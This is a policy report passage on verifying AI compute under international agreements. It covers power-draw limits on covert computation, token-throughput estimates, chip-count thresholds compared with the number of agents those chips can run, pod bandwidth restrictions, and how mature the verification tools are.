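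*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that on A100 chips, a power reading and a check of the number format limit undeclared computation only weakly. In the worst case, they cannot rule out undeclared computation of up to 1.16 times the machine's capacity. Further checks and assumptions reduce this to 0.059 times capacity. A meter can also help to identify the kind of work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) showed that, on one H200 running a small model, software fitted only to recordings of declared serving and idling could reliably distinguish ordinary training from both.

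A few standard meters can measure the power used by a whole data centre, but their readings include cooling and other equipment, which inspectors would have to subtract. Measuring individual chips avoids this but may require changes to the server's design. Some variation would remain even then. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that its training throughput for Llama 3 varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day.

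### How much the estimate improves

An outsider who knew only that the site had 10,000 H100s could place its average output anywhere between 0.9 million and 12 million tokens per second. This range uses the lowest and highest corrected rates from the DeepSeek example and assumes that 45 to 70 per cent of the chips serve users. Verified logs would show that the site produced 6.0 million tokens per second. Inspectors would remove nearly all of the 13-fold uncertainty by learning which model the site runs and how much of its time goes to serving.

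Capacity is higher than the past use recorded in the logs. If the operator moved every chip to the same service, output would rise to about 10.7 million tokens per second with its current software, or 14 million at LMSYS's rate. Inspectors could be fairly confident in that range until the operator changed the model or the software.

Regulators might not see these figures. Baker and colleagues want to reveal as little as possible about an operator's work, and in the strictest version of their scheme inspectors would receive only a yes or no on compliance. If governments wanted to use token counts to estimate capacity, an agreement would have to explicitly allow those counts to leave the site.

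### Chip thresholds and the agents below them

Inspectors can't check every computer, so any inspection regime needs a size threshold. Baker and colleagues consider clusters with thousands of high-end chips and say a practical threshold might be hundreds of thousands. Scher and Thiergart doubt that an agreement could safely exempt sites with only hundreds or a few thousand chips, because developers are getting better at training one model across many sites. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents and would require continuous on-site verification above it.

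All these thresholds are meant mainly to address the risks of developing more powerful models. The table shows how many agents the chips at each threshold could run, using Nvidia's figure of 1.4 agents per H200 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The last column shows how long the same chips would take to do a training run of 10^25 operations at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Threshold | H200s | Agents at once | Time for the training run |
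|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 16 | 22 | 50 years |
| BIS rule on remote access | 750 | 1,050 | 13 months |
| "Thousands" of chips, taken as 5,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 | 2 months |
| "Hundreds of thousands", taken as 100,000 | 100,000 | 140,000 | 3 days |

A cluster at the draft treaty's threshold is far too small for such a training run, yet it could run 22 agents from the day it was switched on. Nvidia gives 57.5 agents per chip for the newer GB300, about 41 times as many as for the H200. A treaty that counted chips would treat the two the same, though 5,000 GB300s could run nearly 290,000 agents. Counting in H100-equivalents reduces the difference to a factor of 16, because each GB300 counts as about two and a half H100s. Even so, GB300s totalling 16 H100-equivalents could run about 370 agents at the rate Nvidia measured in a full rack.

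A limit on the number of chips is still easier to verify than a limit on agents or tokens. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors checking a chip limit would only have to make sure they had found all the large clusters. They wouldn't need compute accounting or re-running, because they wouldn't need to know what the chips were doing.

Scher and Thiergart also propose a restriction on how chips are connected, which would limit training much more than serving. Operators would divide their chips into pods of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each pod and slow links to everything else. Serving text needs little traffic in or out of a pod. At DeepSeek's rates, a pod of 128 chips would take in and send out about 630,000 tokens per second, or 2.5 megabytes per second at four bytes per token. In training, pods working on one model would have to exchange updates for all its parameters.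 For a model with 70 billion parameters, one set of updates is 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and sending it at 2.5 megabytes per second would take more than 15 hours.

Such a limit would hardly reduce serving capacity, so an agreement that relied on it would do little to limit the number of agents. One of Nvidia's 72-chip racks fits inside a pod, and DeepSeek's decode groups of 144 chips would have to shrink only slightly. The operator would need to keep stored caches inside the pod, because reading them takes far more bandwidth than sending text. Scher and Thiergart warn that bandwidth limits could block services that handle images or video, and that better methods of distributed training might make the limits ineffective.

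### What is ready and what stays unknown

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated how feasible each tool was and how long it would take to develop:

| Tool | What it would establish | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips by identifier | Number and type of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Register of chip use | Declared work | High | Under 1 year |
| Limits on links between pods | That pods can't train together efficiently | High | Under 1 year |
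| Comparing power and other readings with recordings of known work | Whether chips do the expected kind of work | High | Under 2 years |
| Re-running samples | Whether declared work took place | Medium | 1 to 5 years |
| Secure processors attached to chips | What the chips compute | Medium | 2 to 5 years |

Inspectors could start counting chips almost immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates on-site inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously. Interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers also require little new technology. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, any of whom might notice a false declaration. It is unclear how reliably they would report it.

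The tools for measuring use are less mature. Baker and colleagues found in early 2025 that most of the technical problems they listed were receiving little or no research. Since then, researchers have tested some of the power methods, but on individual chips. Kimpson and colleagues do not extend their bound to a whole facility, where many chips share power supplies and cooling. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure processors that would attach a "receipt" to each intermediate result, recording the operations that produced it. Adding up the receipts would give the total operations for a finished model without an assumption about utilisation.

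Even if all these tools worked perfectly, inspectors would learn nothing about sites they didn't know existed. The disagreement over how closely capability tracks hardware would also remain, because inspectors would need separate tests of what the agents can do. Baker and colleagues treat testing models as a different problem from checking how operators use their chips, and describe existing tests as limited.

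If verification is too weak, the draft treaty would require operators to switch the chips off and inspectors to check continually that they stayed off. Scher and Thiergart expect that power readings, combined with knowledge of any generators on the site, would probably be enough for that check.
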